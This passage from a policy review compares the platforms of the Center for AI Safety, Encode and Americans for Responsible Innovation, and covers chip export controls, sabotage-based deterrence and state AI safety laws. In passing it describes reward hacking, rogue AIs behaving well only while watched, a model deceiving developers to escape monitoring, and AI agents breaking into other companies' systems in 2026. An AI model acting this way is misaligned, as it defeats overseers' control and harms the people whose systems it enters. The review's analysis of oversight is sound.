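He thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely of the plan's major elements to happen. A possible substitute is an auditing device that one country's AI would use to inspect the other's data centres. The AI would report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and inspectors would then destroy the device so that it could not carry away secrets. No working version exists yet. The device would give governments much of the verification they need, but the public would learn nothing about the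 models' values, and companies elsewhere would have no published methods to help them catch up.

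## Center for AI Safety: several sources of risk, several remedies

The Center for AI Safety, founded by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, lists several ways AI could cause a catastrophe and proposes remedies for each, whereas the AI Futures Project tests its policies against one detailed scenario.

The center is best known for a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites it as evidence that pioneers of deep learning such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear the technology they helped create. The statement leaves out how AI might cause extinction, when, and what governments should do about it. That made it easy to sign, since people who want a halt to AI development and people who want better export controls can both agree with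 it.

### Four sources of risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause: malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AIs.

**Malicious use.** AI could give dangerous skills to many more people, and a single attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens. If one person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, that group would probably include nobody who did, but if AI expanded it to 30 million, it would include about 30. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing safe drugs so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX.

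The paper's remedies include restricting access to AI with biological research abilities, checking customers' identities, detecting outbreaks earlier and making developers legally liable for harm. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against overcorrecting. A government that restricted AI to a few trusted groups and monitored everyone else might stop terrorists, but it could also use those powers to stay in office permanently.

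**AI race.** Competition can push countries and companies into risks that none of them wants. Military leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they thought they would otherwise have a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If two rivals each accepted that risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 19 percent, and neither side would have gained an advantage. In one of the paper's stories, several militaries let AI systems retaliate automatically because they don't trust their rivals to refrain. One system mistakenly detects an attack and starts a war that ends before anyone works out the cause.

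Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They propose safety regulations that apply to every developer, international agreements with strong verification, and human control over nuclear launches. They think governments may eventually need to take direct control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project like the physics laboratory CERN.

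**Organizational risks.** Accidents can happen even without malicious actors or competitive pressure. OpenAI researchers tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model. The model was supposed to become more helpful, but overnight it learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. The paper's remedies include outside testers, internal audits, a chief risk officer and a rule that companies must make a positive case for safety before they start training. It also suggests that at least 30 percent of a company's research scientists work on safety.

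Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to use several layers of protection because each will miss some dangerous faults. If three layers each miss 10 percent of these faults, and their failures are independent, one fault in a thousand gets through. If all three miss the same faults, one in ten gets through, as it would with a single layer.

**Rogue AIs.** Developers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they train AI on something easier to measure. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system found a place where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it outscored an ordinary racer without finishing the course. A much more capable system might exploit loopholes with worse consequences, seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and behave well only while people were watching.

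Here the paper mostly recommends technical research, such as finding ways to detect dishonesty inside a model. It also recommends keeping AI out of risky uses, such as pursuing open-ended goals in the real world, until developers have shown that this is safe. It proposes an international off-switch that could rapidly shut down AI systems everywhere. MIRI wants something similar, but as preparation for a halt that might last decades, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues present theirs as an emergency measure.

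The four sources of risk can also make each other worse. A company in a race might spend less on security, which could let thieves steal a model and sell it to terrorists. Better security would help prevent this even if the race continued.

### The Action Fund's four priorities

*Action Fund Policy Priorities* sets out the current requests of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm. The document doesn't relate them to the four sources of risk, so the last column of this table is an inference.

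| Priority | Main requests | Source of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | Federal funding, faster permits, easier immigration for skilled workers | None directly |
| Compute security | Stronger export controls, a chip registry, chips that stop working in unauthorised countries | Mostly malicious use |
| Malicious use | Safeguards, customer reporting requirements, whistleblower protection | Malicious use |
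| Global cooperation | American leadership of the network of AI safety institutes, shared export controls, common standards | AI race |

The Action Fund justifies the first priority by warning that China might invade Taiwan, where nearly all of America's advanced AI chips are made. China could then keep expanding its computing power while the United States fell far behind. This is a reason to build factories elsewhere, but a loss of American competitiveness isn't one of the four sources of risk.

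The Action Fund gives the least attention to organizational accidents and rogue AIs. It asks for whistleblower protections, which could help expose careless companies, but it presents them as a way to prevent malicious use. It doesn't ask for audits, chief risk officers or a safety case before training. In the past it has supported stricter rules for developers, such as SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that it co-sponsored and the governor vetoed in 2024.

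The Center for AI Safety itself works on rogue AI mainly through research. According to its *Compute Cluster*, it gives outside safety researchers free use of 80 A100 chips because many can't afford to run large models. This division of labour makes some sense, since a law can't require companies to use an alignment method that nobody has invented. But the Action Fund's priorities don't include a law that would make companies slow down until somebody invents one.

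### The Chip Security Act

In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill meant to stop chip smuggling. It cited an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, illegally reached China in 2024. If all of them matched the H100 and somebody ran them together, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 hours. Smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers, so the danger is smaller than that, but not trivial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee scheduled a session to amend and vote on the bill for 26 March, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026).

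CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the bill's two phases. Exported AI chips would need location verification within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would then study further measures, such as tamper resistance or ways to throttle a chip, and could make them mandatory within two years.

A server can verify a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres, since the signal has to travel both ways. If a company in Singapore secretly shipped its chips to mainland China, more than 2,000 kilometres away, they would need at least about 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, however fast the connection. Several servers together can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres,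 which is usually enough to identify the country.

Knowing that a chip has moved doesn't stop anyone from using it, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's priorities include "geofencing", which would make a chip unusable in the wrong country. Yet the Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* (December 2025) agrees with Nvidia that chips should have no kill switches and praises the bill for ruling them out. Geofencing seems to be a kill switch that responds to location. The Action Fund may have softened its position to help the bill pass, but its older demand for geofencing remains among its priorities.

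Location checks also don't restrict how a chip's lawful owner uses it. For example, OpenAI did not need smuggled chips to run the agents that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. The bill could help keep powerful AI away from terrorists and slow down a rival, but it would do little about an accident or a rogue AI in an American data centre.

The Action Fund aims most of its work at lawmakers, but its sister organization has started to seek wider support. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) launched three public campaigns to mobilise online creators and the music industry, among others.

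### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

*Superintelligence Strategy* helps explain the Action Fund's emphasis on chips. Hendrycks wrote the paper, published in March 2025, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. It treats AI as a national security problem with three main threats: rival states, terrorists and loss of control.

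Hendrycks and colleagues reject leaving the industry alone, because it would put dangerous AI within reach of terrorists. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, because China would see the facility by satellite and wouldn't wait for it to succeed. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and nobody could check that rivals had stopped. This objection is fair against a voluntary pause but weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which has inspectors and allows members to disrupt a project that breaks the rules.

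**Deterrence.** *Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose Chinese intelligence learned that an American project was about to automate AI research completely. China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of the resulting AI and at their mercy if they kept control, so it would have a reason to sabotage the project. American leaders who understood this would have a reason not to start it.

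A country could begin with espionage and then secretly degrade a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the power or cooling systems, first by hacking and then with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are too vulnerable for their owners to prevent this. Ordinary data centres can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and underground ones take three to five times as long to build, which gives rivals years to sabotage them during construction.

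**Nonproliferation.** Threats are less likely to work on terrorists, so the paper proposes keeping dangerous AI away from them. Governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and companies would protect their models' weights and screen customers. Countries would also agree not to release the weights of any AI that matched an expert virologist's abilities. The paper recommends legal liability over licensing for developers, because best practices change quickly and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up, but it also recommends mandatory government tests of developers' safeguards.

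**Competitiveness.** The United States would build chips and drones at home and make it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate, to stay strong without racing to superintelligence. Laws would require AI agents to take reasonable care, avoid lying and be loyal to the people they work for.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "a call to action" in *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. Later that month, the group built its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan around the paper's three pillars, as summarised in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. For nonproliferation, the group asked for chip licensing and mandatory location verification. For deterrence, it wanted more intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities and stronger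 reporting requirements for American developers. For competitiveness, it repeated the paper's recommendations on chips, immigration and drones.

The submission and the current priorities are not entirely consistent. The submission suggested that the US AI Safety Institute might concentrate on enforcing export controls, whereas the priorities call for the United States to lead the international network of such institutes. An institute focused on enforcement would have less time to develop shared safety tests with other countries. The priorities also omit offensive cyber capabilities.

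But deterrence may still be prominent in the group's thinking. A banner across the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's website advertises a "new proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation" without naming it. The proposal is probably *Superintelligence Strategy*, although that paper is no longer new. The paper is largely about keeping AI rivalry from escalating, and the Action Fund lists no other proposal of that kind among its posts up to March 2026.

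### Could threats of sabotage start a war?

The main objection to MAIM is that it could cause the escalation it is supposed to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it threatens military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage from within, a country that wanted to stop one could threaten only a missile attack. Its leaders would have to choose between accepting a project they feared and bombing a nuclear power. For similar reasons, Barnett and Scher at MIRI rated the risk of war as high in a future that relied on threats of sabotage.

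Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are not calling for attacks. They compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without advocating nuclear war. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the paper recommends that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects, and the Action Fund asked the US government to do so. Still, a state can acquire this ability as a deterrent without wanting to use it.

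Their more substantial answer is a set of measures to keep sabotage limited. Rivals would state in advance what they might do at each stage, so that no one would mistake a cyberattack for the start of a wider war. They would improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks so that they had less need for missiles. Companies would build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help countries distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Countries would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles.

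These measures would reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, but they don't fully resolve the worry about projects that resist hacking, because companies have good reasons to improve their security whatever diplomats agree. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that can stop well-funded terrorists but not a superpower, since they consider security against a superpower impractical and destabilising. In 2023, Hendrycks and his co-authors expected that companies might eventually need security that matches or exceeds that of the best government agencies. Engineers may find it difficult to keep security strong enough to stop terrorists but not a superpower, especially as AI makes both attackers and defenders more capable.

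Deterrence also has to work quickly. The paper suggests that fully automated research might fit a decade of progress into a year. If a rival needed three months to discover such a project and decide what to do, the project would already have made two and a half years of progress. The threat might still deter a leader who expected to be caught in time, but not one who thought three months would be enough to win.

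*Against racing to AGI* also doubts that deterrence would permanently halt AI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect it to either. They hope the standoff will give countries time to grow richer and less hostile, after which they could develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits. The AI Futures Project hopes for a similar outcome but would start by negotiating a deal, while Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage can restrain countries before they reach one.

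### Competing without racing

The center warned in its 2023 overview that military superiority does not guarantee security, because rivals respond and everyone ends up in greater danger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund nevertheless describes its purpose as maintaining US leadership in AI, and in its Action Plan submission it referred to keeping America's "edge in the AI race". In September 2025 the fund argued that location verification would let American companies export more chips and keep American AI dominant. It has also joined a coalition that wants to make American science ten times faster by 2030, partly through investment in AI and computing, according to *Joining the ASAP Coalition*.

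These positions can be reconciled, because Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a race to be the only country with superintelligence, not competition in general. They want countries to compete in making chips and drones instead. An American chip factory could make the world more stable, since a war over Taiwan might otherwise give China a decisive lead in AI. This argument would be fairly strong if the United States built the factory only as insurance and didn't increase its total chip supply.

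It is weaker if the factory adds to the supply of chips. Unlike drones, the chips that serve customers can also train a more capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train models and their performance on standard tests. Unless something limits how companies use new chips, winning the contest in manufacturing also helps a country win the race to superintelligence.

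Hendrycks and colleagues rely on fear of sabotage to provide that limit. If deterrence works, companies can use the extra chips for services and modest improvements. If it fails, the Action Fund will have helped supply chips for the race that its parent organization considers the most likely route to catastrophe. The Action Fund could reduce this danger by asking for limits on automated research in the United States as well as for more chips, but its priorities don't include such limits.

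Some of this language may also be meant to win votes from both parties, so it may not reflect what the Action Fund's staff privately think about races.

### What Hendrycks and the Action Fund expect

The Action Fund's priorities contain no forecast. Krovi endorsed *Superintelligence Strategy*, so the paper is reasonable evidence of the Action Fund's beliefs, but it gives no date for superintelligence either. In the 2023 overview, Hendrycks and his co-authors thought AI might surpass people at nearly everything "relatively soon", and argued that uncertainty about timelines was a reason to start work immediately. Some of the Action Fund's requests make more sense if superintelligence is further away. A new chip factory takes years to build, so it would be of little use if superintelligence arrived in 2028.

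Both papers present a fast takeoff as plausible. They describe a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class research at 100 times human speed. The 2023 overview suggests that such a workforce might make decades of progress in a few months. The 2025 paper uses a more cautious example, a tenfold acceleration.

Hendrycks and colleagues think developers can now control individual AI systems reasonably well, though imperfectly. But they consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let AI research run itself at full speed. They doubt that any single technical solution would fix this, because the AI systems and their faults would keep changing. People would need to keep updating the safeguards and inspecting the work. They would therefore accept automated AI research only if it were slow and closely supervised.

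This forecast is nearly as alarming as MIRI's but leads to a very different platform, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to obstruct each other's most dangerous projects, while MIRI expects threats of such obstruction to fail or start a war. The platforms also differ because loss of control is only part of Hendrycks and colleagues' case for action.

If each of the four sources had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the total risk would be about 19 percent. Ruling out rogue AI would lower the total only to about 14 percent. Customer checks would still help against terrorists, and agreements between governments would still help prevent an automated war, but MIRI's demand for a long halt would lose most of its justification.

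The Action Fund gets only part of this protection because its requests don't cover the four sources of risk evenly. Its platform would look well chosen if terrorists turned out to be the main danger, but a chip registry and customer checks would do little to prevent harm from a careless American company or a model that deceived its developers.

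## Encode: state laws and the fight over preemption

In 2024 Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The Action Fund now concentrates on chips and national security. Encode still works in the states and has helped pass weaker laws in California and New York and a somewhat stronger one in Illinois. Congress could override all three, so Encode also spends much of its effort defending them.

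### From student network to lobbying group

When Revanur founded Encode at 15, she worried mainly that people would hand decisions to AI systems that weren't good enough, for instance in criminal justice. Encode's members testified for restrictions on facial recognition. She told 80,000 Hours that friends had tried and failed to interest her in catastrophic risk. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out during her first year of college, and now worries more that society underestimates AI.

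Encode once described itself as the world's largest network of young people working on AI, with 600 students. Revanur found it hard to get political results from unpaid volunteers, and Encode is now a small professional team. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, and it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies.

Encode's *Our values and priorities*, which it updated after Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, lists three aims: preventing AI-enabled catastrophe, keeping children and families safe online, and preventing extreme concentration of power. Encode deliberately combines current and emerging risks, and it once published a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute rejecting the idea that governments must choose between them. Its record includes a federal law against deepfake pornography and a US policy that AI must never compromise nuclear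 safeguards.

Encode's current demands on frontier AI are fairly consistent across its statements. It wants companies to disclose the risks of their models, including models they use only internally, and to report serious incidents. It also wants independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Revanur asks for a federal standard that goes beyond the state laws, and for better funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

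### What each law gained and lost

SB 1047 was the most ambitious of the bills. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut it down. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused harm, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

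Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) was that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. But he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts to propose a better approach.

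**California.** When the experts published a draft report in March 2025, Encode (2025) especially welcomed its recommendations for third-party audits and whistleblower protections, because both had been key parts of SB 1047. Encode then co-sponsored SB 53, which Newsom signed that autumn. The law kept the whistleblower protections but not the audits.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

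The bill never included SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on risky releases. Late amendments removed the audits that would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside experts who test models are not covered.

Encode did keep the law's coverage of models that companies use only internally, which Revanur considers one of the group's main achievements. Developers must send the state a summary of the risks from these models, normally every three months. The public can't see the summaries, but without them the state might know nothing about the most capable models until companies released them.

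**New York.** The state legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. It had already removed a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a near copy of SB 53, and legislators won back only a few of their provisions, as City & State New York (2025) reported.

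One surviving provision, which Encode highlights in its own account, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Developers must still publish safety plans but no longer have to do so before releasing a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The law also creates an oversight office, funded by developer fees, that can add reporting requirements without a new legislative vote.

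**Illinois.** Encode lobbied to restore in Illinois the audits it had lost in California. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The three laws differ most in these provisions:

| Law | Independent audits | Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Removed before passage | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Removed before passage | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
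| Illinois SB 315 | Required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Revanur argues that each law makes the next one easier, because legislators elsewhere see a governor sign an AI safety law and get credit for it. Illinois is decent evidence for this, since OpenAI endorsed the bill, including its audits, although Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws. But fines remain far below those in SB 1047, and none of the three laws includes that bill's ban on risky releases.

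### The campaign over OpenAI's structure

Encode has also tried to influence OpenAI's corporate governance. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2025 was restructuring its business as a for-profit company. Encode wanted the nonprofit to keep control and to receive more money from the restructuring. Encode filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the change and helped lead a coalition called Not For Private Gain.

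Such control could matter in cases the law doesn't cover. Suppose OpenAI built a very profitable model that its safety staff considered dangerous. No state law would forbid releasing it, but a board with a legal duty to a public mission could refuse to.

The campaign overlapped with the final negotiations over SB 53. In late summer 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home during dinner to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI called the subpoena routine litigation, while Revanur feared the company was trying to intimidate its critics.

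OpenAI completed the restructuring late in 2025. Encode lists an improved outcome among its wins, though it is hard to know what the company and the state officials reviewing the plan would have done without the campaign. A jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so the lawsuit didn't settle whether the restructuring was proper.

### The attempts at preemption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to block state AI laws for ten years. Encode organized five open letters against the moratorium in six weeks, representing more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The National Whistleblower Center (2025) cited that vote in December when it urged Congress to reject further attempts. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by then Republicans were already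 circulating new preemption language.

President Trump signed an executive order that December to limit state regulation of AI, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, but it can't repeal them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). That is mostly right, although an agency can sometimes override state law using powers Congress has given it.

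Congress is the more serious threat. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Encode supported a petition in which more than 3,800 voters in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, asked her not to back preemption.

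A Senate bill under negotiation in September would override state AI laws but offer more in return, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. Nobody had published a text, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

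That proposal is a difficult test for Encode, which says it opposes preemption "without a robust federal standard". A federal power to block releases would go further than any law Encode has helped pass. But Congress could create the power and then fail to fund the staff to use it.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposed federal framework could also leave a gap in regulation, because Congress can abolish state laws immediately but federal testing and enforcement take years to build. If preemption began in 2027 and the federal system started working in 2029, developers would face neither set of rules for two years. Congress could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was ready.

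Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January after winning the November midterms, which may make a federal standard more likely. But in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) don't expect the result to end the patchwork of state laws.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't sensibly follow fifty sets of AI rules. State legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills. Because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, the strictest large state could set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Even Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork.

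States also often have less expertise than the federal government and weaker protection for sensitive information, as Revanur concedes. If ten states each collected confidential reports on unreleased models, foreign spies could try to steal them from any of the ten.

The patchwork argument is weaker against the laws Encode has helped pass, because they are similar to one another. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around published safety plans. OpenAI even encourages large states to copy one another until their laws amount to a national standard, a strategy its chief lobbyist calls "reverse federalism". However, the company generally prefers weaker laws than Encode does.

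Encode supported SB 53 even though the law prevents California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so it evidently doesn't object to preemption as such. Revanur argues that state laws provide bargaining power, because Congress might have offered a voluntary federal framework if California had passed nothing, but now has to offer more than the states already have.

That bargaining power depends on a broad coalition, including parents who want to protect laws on chatbots and musicians who want to protect laws against voice cloning. Revanur admits that it is easier to unite such groups against something than for something. A bill that overrode only the laws on catastrophic risk could divide them, because it would leave alone the laws that many members care about.

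### Would warnings come in time?

Encode says that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and that there is limited time to get policy right. It says it bet on states because they can move quickly, and the three laws support that belief. Its priorities don't give a date for superintelligence or estimate takeoff speed.

Revanur personally thinks the risks could be high enough within a year or two to require more aggressive measures. She says many advocates expect a "warning shot", such as a disruptive cyberattack, to create the political will for those measures, though she hopes one won't be needed.

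Encode appears to believe that danger will become apparent early enough for governments to react, but this is partly an inference. A disclosure law prevents a catastrophe only if a developer notices the danger and reports it while officials still have time to act. Encode's emphasis on reporting suggests that it thinks this is reasonably likely, but it could also support such laws because they are the best it can get.

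The OpenAI incidents in the summer of 2026 provided an early warning. But the AI platform Hugging Face, one of the victims, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. It counts loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Late amendments limited some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, which made the law less useful as an early warning.

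A fast takeoff would leave even less time. In the imaginary laboratory, all the AI successors arrive within eight months. A developer that sent California a summary every three months would send one in month three, before any successor existed, and another in month six, just as the second successor was finished. The third summary would arrive in month nine, after the takeoff was over. Even if officials understood the danger in month six, SB 53 would give them no power to stop the project.

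### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of disclosure laws reply that governments need information before they can write stronger rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says transparency provides information that later policy will need. *Radical Optionality* adds that reporting requirements give officials practice in collecting and analysing sensitive information about frontier AI. That experience should help them recognise an alarming safety report sooner.

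The laws also make voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's published plan says it will not release a model that can help novices make biological weapons, and it releases one anyway, California can fine it. This also helps careful companies, which might otherwise disclose less to keep up with competitors. But a company can still weaken its plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

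Calvin argues that transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections improve safety without restricting companies much, so they are worth having even if the danger turns out to be small. He also thinks leaving AI unregulated could lead to an accident like Chernobyl, after which the public might demand much harsher rules than the industry would face now.

Groups that expect a fast takeoff can accept this reasoning too. The AI Futures Project and the Future of Life Institute supported SB 53, although they want far stronger measures. For them, a disclosure law is useful as long as it doesn't replace or delay those measures.

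Delay is the harder problem for Encode's approach. Revanur wants to introduce stronger rules step by step, and suspects that SB 1047 may have provoked a backlash by requiring too much too soon. But after the veto of SB 1047, it took almost two years to get audits into law in one state. If Kokotajlo is right that AI research will probably be fully automated by the end of 2028, Encode may have time for only one more step of that size.

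## Americans for Responsible Innovation: federal oversight

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worked with Encode against preemption in 2026, but its main goal is a federal regulator. The regulator would set minimum safety standards for the largest AI developers, inspect them, and have the power to order them to stop dangerous work. ARI published this plan in August 2026. Its older list of priorities is broader and mostly milder.

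### The published priorities

ARI's *Our Priorities* contains 26 recommendations. The first is to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, and write it into law. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by about May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, but companies take part voluntarily. The office also depends on each administration's support because it has no statute of its own.

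ARI wants "Right to Warn" protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. It also wants generous funding for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students computing power and datasets they couldn't otherwise afford. It opposes preempting state AI laws unless strong federal rules provide adequate safeguards.

ARI's other requests deal with specific harms. Chatbots would have to disclose that they aren't human, artists could keep their work out of training data, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous material. ARI's *Research* page lists 2026 reports on children's use of chatbots, autonomous weapons and the electricity that data centres consume.

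ARI asks for tighter export controls on advanced chips and model weights, and more money to enforce them. It would also make American cloud providers verify their customers' identities, since a Chinese company that can't buy a chip might still rent one. In April 2026 ARI welcomed a House committee's approval of two chip bills, the MATCH Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. But it also wants faster permits for data centres, which would help American companies train larger models sooner.

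### How federal inspection would work

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the August blueprint, applies to the handful of developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety plan covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control.

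California, New York and Illinois already require safety plans, but a company can write a weak plan and follow it perfectly. ARI wants a federal regulator to set and periodically revise minimum standards for the plans. Government examiners would check whether each plan met the standards and whether the company followed it. Some would test the models, while others would continuously supervise the company, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

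Private auditors might later take over some of this work. Developers would pay for the audits through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Only the government could impose penalties or judge whether a plan was adequate. ARI doesn't say how large the fines should be.

In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to a model's development, internal use or release. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent.

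**Whistleblowers.** Suppose an engineer finds that her company has skipped a hacking test that its safety plan promises. The law would protect her if she told the regulator. Her report could trigger a special examination, in which inspectors would look for the test records and run the test themselves. If the company had broken its plan, the regulator could penalise it. If the model also posed an imminent danger, officials could order the company to withdraw it. Without her report, the missing test might go unnoticed until the next scheduled examination.

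**Automated research.** Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research was done by AI, and would report any major change within four business days of discovering it. The reports would be mostly confidential and include figures that inspectors could check, such as the share of AI-produced work that a person had reviewed. If agents made 50,000 changes to a company's code in a week and staff reviewed 4,000, the review rate would be 8 percent. A fall to 2 percent the next quarter would be a warning that people were losing track of the work. Companies could face penalties for knowingly false reports, but not for truthful ones.

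In the hypothetical laboratory where AI builds its first successor in month four, officials would probably hear about it within days, much sooner than under California's law, but they might still struggle to stop the project. A system that has only written a better version of itself hasn't harmed anyone, so a court might not find severe harm imminent. ARI partly addresses this by requiring each safety plan to state when the company must stop, and by halting work while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. Those rules could apply before an emergency, provided the regulator had set demanding standards for automated research.

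### The federal bills of 2026

The American Leadership in AI Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced in April, included much of what ARI had asked for. It would put CAISI into law with $10 million, establish the research resource and protect whistleblowers. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called it "a thoughtful proposal" but said the next step had to be mandatory testing (MacKenzie, *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*). PYMNTS described the package as something of a placeholder until the next Congress (*Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill*, 2026).

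The Great American AI Act, the draft bill that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June, was a harder case for ARI. Roll Call reported that the bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, require audits twice a year, and fine developers up to $1 million a day. After four days, a violation could cost more than the maximum fine in any of the three state laws. But the draft would also preempt state laws for three years, a provision that Encode opposed.

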